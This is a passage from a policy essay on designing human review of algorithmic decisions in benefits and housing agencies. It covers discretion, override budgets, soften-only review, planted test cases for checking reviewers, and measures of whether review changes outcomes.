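A reviewer needs more choices than "accept" and "reject". She should be able to delay a refusal, ask for a document, grant part of what the applicant wants or offer another kind of help. She shouldn't be able to change the public weight on need, because then different officials would treat equally severe needs differently. A supervisor who wants to reverse a decision that depends on what the applicant said should also call the applicant, rather than rely on the file alone.

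The agency also has to tell reviewers what counts as a good reason to depart from the output. Green criticizes many policies for requiring both consistency and flexibility without addressing the conflict between them. In his reading of *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use risk scores at sentencing provided that the scores didn't change their decisions. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it told staff to use their judgment and then treated every departure from the score as an error.

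Reviewers should have to write as much to accept an output as to reject it. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to rate an inmate's risk of reoffending. If an official changes the rating, a different person has to validate the change. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, even though only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The extra validation may not explain why they disagree so rarely, but it gives a busy official one more reason to leave a rating alone.

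Reviewers could answer the same question whether they accept or change a decision: "What did you learn about this person's circumstances, and why did or didn't it change the decision?" A reviewer who accepts a refusal would then have to write that she knew about the former partner and explain why that didn't matter, or admit that she hadn't asked.

### The costs of giving people discretion

Discretion can let in inconsistency and prejudice, as the bail judges and the football results showed. A procedure that depends on explanations also favours people who explain themselves well. One tenant may send a clear page with dates and a police reference number, while another with the same history may write "had problems at home". A reviewer who acts on letters alone will help the first tenant and refuse the second, who may be worse off. Calling both and asking them the same questions would reduce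 the gap, as would interpreters and intermediaries. Random calls also help because they reach people who didn't know how to ask.

Agencies can also reduce inconsistency over time. If reviewers keep making an exception for debts that a violent partner ran up, the agency can make it a rule. Applicants then no longer need a sympathetic reviewer or a well-written letter to benefit from it.

### A limited number of exceptions

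An agency that worries about discretion might give reviewers a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a caseworker should use them. In their model, two households compete for a place in each period. The default gives it to the worse-off one, and an override gives it to the other when that household would gain more. Let $V(\tau, k)$ be the total welfare she can expect with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left. She should use an override now only if the gain is at least

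$$V(\tau - 1, k) - V(\tau - 1, k - 1),$$

which is what keeping that override for later is worth.

Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two days to use it. Half the time, the default already gives the place to the household that would gain more, so an override would achieve nothing. Otherwise, an override would gain 10 points on average. Tomorrow's expected gain is therefore 5 points, so she should use the override today only if it would gain at least that much.

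How often the reviewer should override depends on how much the gains vary, not on the units used to measure them. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, as when a flat saves someone's life, she should keep her overrides for those rare cases. If the gains are all fairly similar, waiting has little value, and she should override more readily from the start.

This model has the opposite default to the rent software, which ignores need and would have to be overridden to take need into account. The same mathematics would apply if the agency could quantify how much good each need-based exception does, but the agency finds that number the hardest to supply.

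Pokharel and colleagues also went back to the St. Louis homelessness records, where caseworkers had no cap on overrides, and again compared decisions with a rule fitted to them. The odds that a caseworker departed from the rule were about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. When more people than usual had just left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send someone to a shelter if the rule would have given that person a transitional place. Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain the Monday effect. Even so, a household's chance of an exception seems to have depended partly on when it arrived.

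A hard cap would make this worse for people in hardship. After a factory closes or a street floods, many good cases arrive in the same week, and the agency would have to refuse families once it reached the cap. A reserve seems better where supply is already limited. The city could hold back 10 of its 100 rent grants for applicants whom the ranking serves badly, and release any left at the end of the year. Ten people high on the ranking might then wait or miss out, so the council should decide the size of the reserve along with the weights.

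### Review that can only soften

Another safeguard is to let reviewers make a decision kinder but never harsher. This rule would have prevented the many overrides in Georgia's parole system and in the mid-Atlantic bail courts that were harsher than the software recommended. It would also let claimants ask for a review without risking a harsher decision, which matters to those who are afraid to draw attention to themselves.

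This works best for debts, penalties and suspended payments, where leniency mostly costs the agency money. It makes less sense when people compete for the same thing. If the reviewer gives household A the place, household B loses it and so receives a harsher decision. In child protection, it often isn't clear which decision is the lenient one.

Softening decisions can also be unfair. If reviewers forgive 20% of debts in one neighbourhood and 5% in another with similar problems, nobody has been treated more harshly than the software proposed, but residents of the second neighbourhood still have grounds for complaint. Managers may also respond to a generous review stage by making the automatic decisions stricter, which hurts everyone who doesn't ask for a review. A public threshold would make that change harder to hide.

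### Checking the reviewers

Second reviewers can catch prejudice and carelessness if they form their own view before learning what the first reviewer decided. They add little if they see only the form, so they also need the notes from the call and sometimes need to make another call themselves.

The agency can plant test cases to check whether reviewers notice what they should. It invents an applicant, adds the file to the day's work and sees how the reviewer handles it. A wrong date of birth tests whether reviewers read the file, but not whether they pay attention to need. To test that, the agency can use the pairs of files that would also test a language model, identical except for one sentence about, say, the brother's funeral, and show each version to a different reviewer. It could test whether reviewers find unrecorded facts by having an actor answer the phone and mention the funeral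 only if asked about the missed appointment.

Testing with planted pairs takes far fewer files than auditing ordinary cases, because the agency already knows which fact should matter. If the added sentence changes the outcome in half of 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. But planted cases cover only the troubles their writers thought of. They also take reviewers' time away from real applicants, and staff will resent them if managers use them to punish individuals. The agency should tell reviewers that planted cases exist and use the results mainly to change the procedure.

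Auditors can also read a sample of the written reasons. If reviewers write "no exceptional circumstances" on every refusal, something is wrong. A good reason is weaker evidence that the review is working, because people can decide first and justify the decision later. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese court where judges reached their decisions and then asked a language model to justify them. An agency can make this harder by having reviewers write their reasons before they see the system's output, without help from a model, and by letting auditors compare the reasons with the notes of the call.

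### Signs that review is working

The override rate can't show that need is changing outcomes. These measures come closer:

| Measure | Encouraging result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test files | Adding a relevant hardship changes the outcome | Covers only hardships that the testers imagined |
| New facts from calls | Calls often bring out facts that were not on file, and some of these change decisions | Staff may record trivial facts |
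| Provisional and final decisions | Reviewers change their minds when the output points to something they missed, and otherwise hold their view | Doesn't show who was right |
| Results by reviewer, with cases allocated at random | Reviewers grant similar shares of requests | They may all be equally harsh |
| Results by group and by quality of writing | People in similar trouble get similar help | Depends on knowing who is in similar trouble |
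| Delays and abandoned applications | Urgent cases don't wait longer than before | Some people give up without telling anyone |
| Evictions, hospital admissions or debts afterwards | Fewer serious harms than in similar cases without review | Takes a long time to measure |

The harm that review prevents matters most, but it takes a long time to measure. Suppose 20% of refused applicants are normally evicted within a year, and the city compares a random sample of cases given full review with similar cases that were not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, it needs about 900 people in each group, which takes 90 working days at 10 reviews a day. To detect a fall to 18%, it needs about 6,000 in each group, which takes more than two years. Even a useful programme might have an effect no larger than that, because most applicants have no hidden fact that would change the decision.

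The city can run the paired files in a few weeks and should do so before it relies on reviewers. If the sentence about the funeral never changes a decision, the city should stop telling applicants that a person has considered their circumstances.
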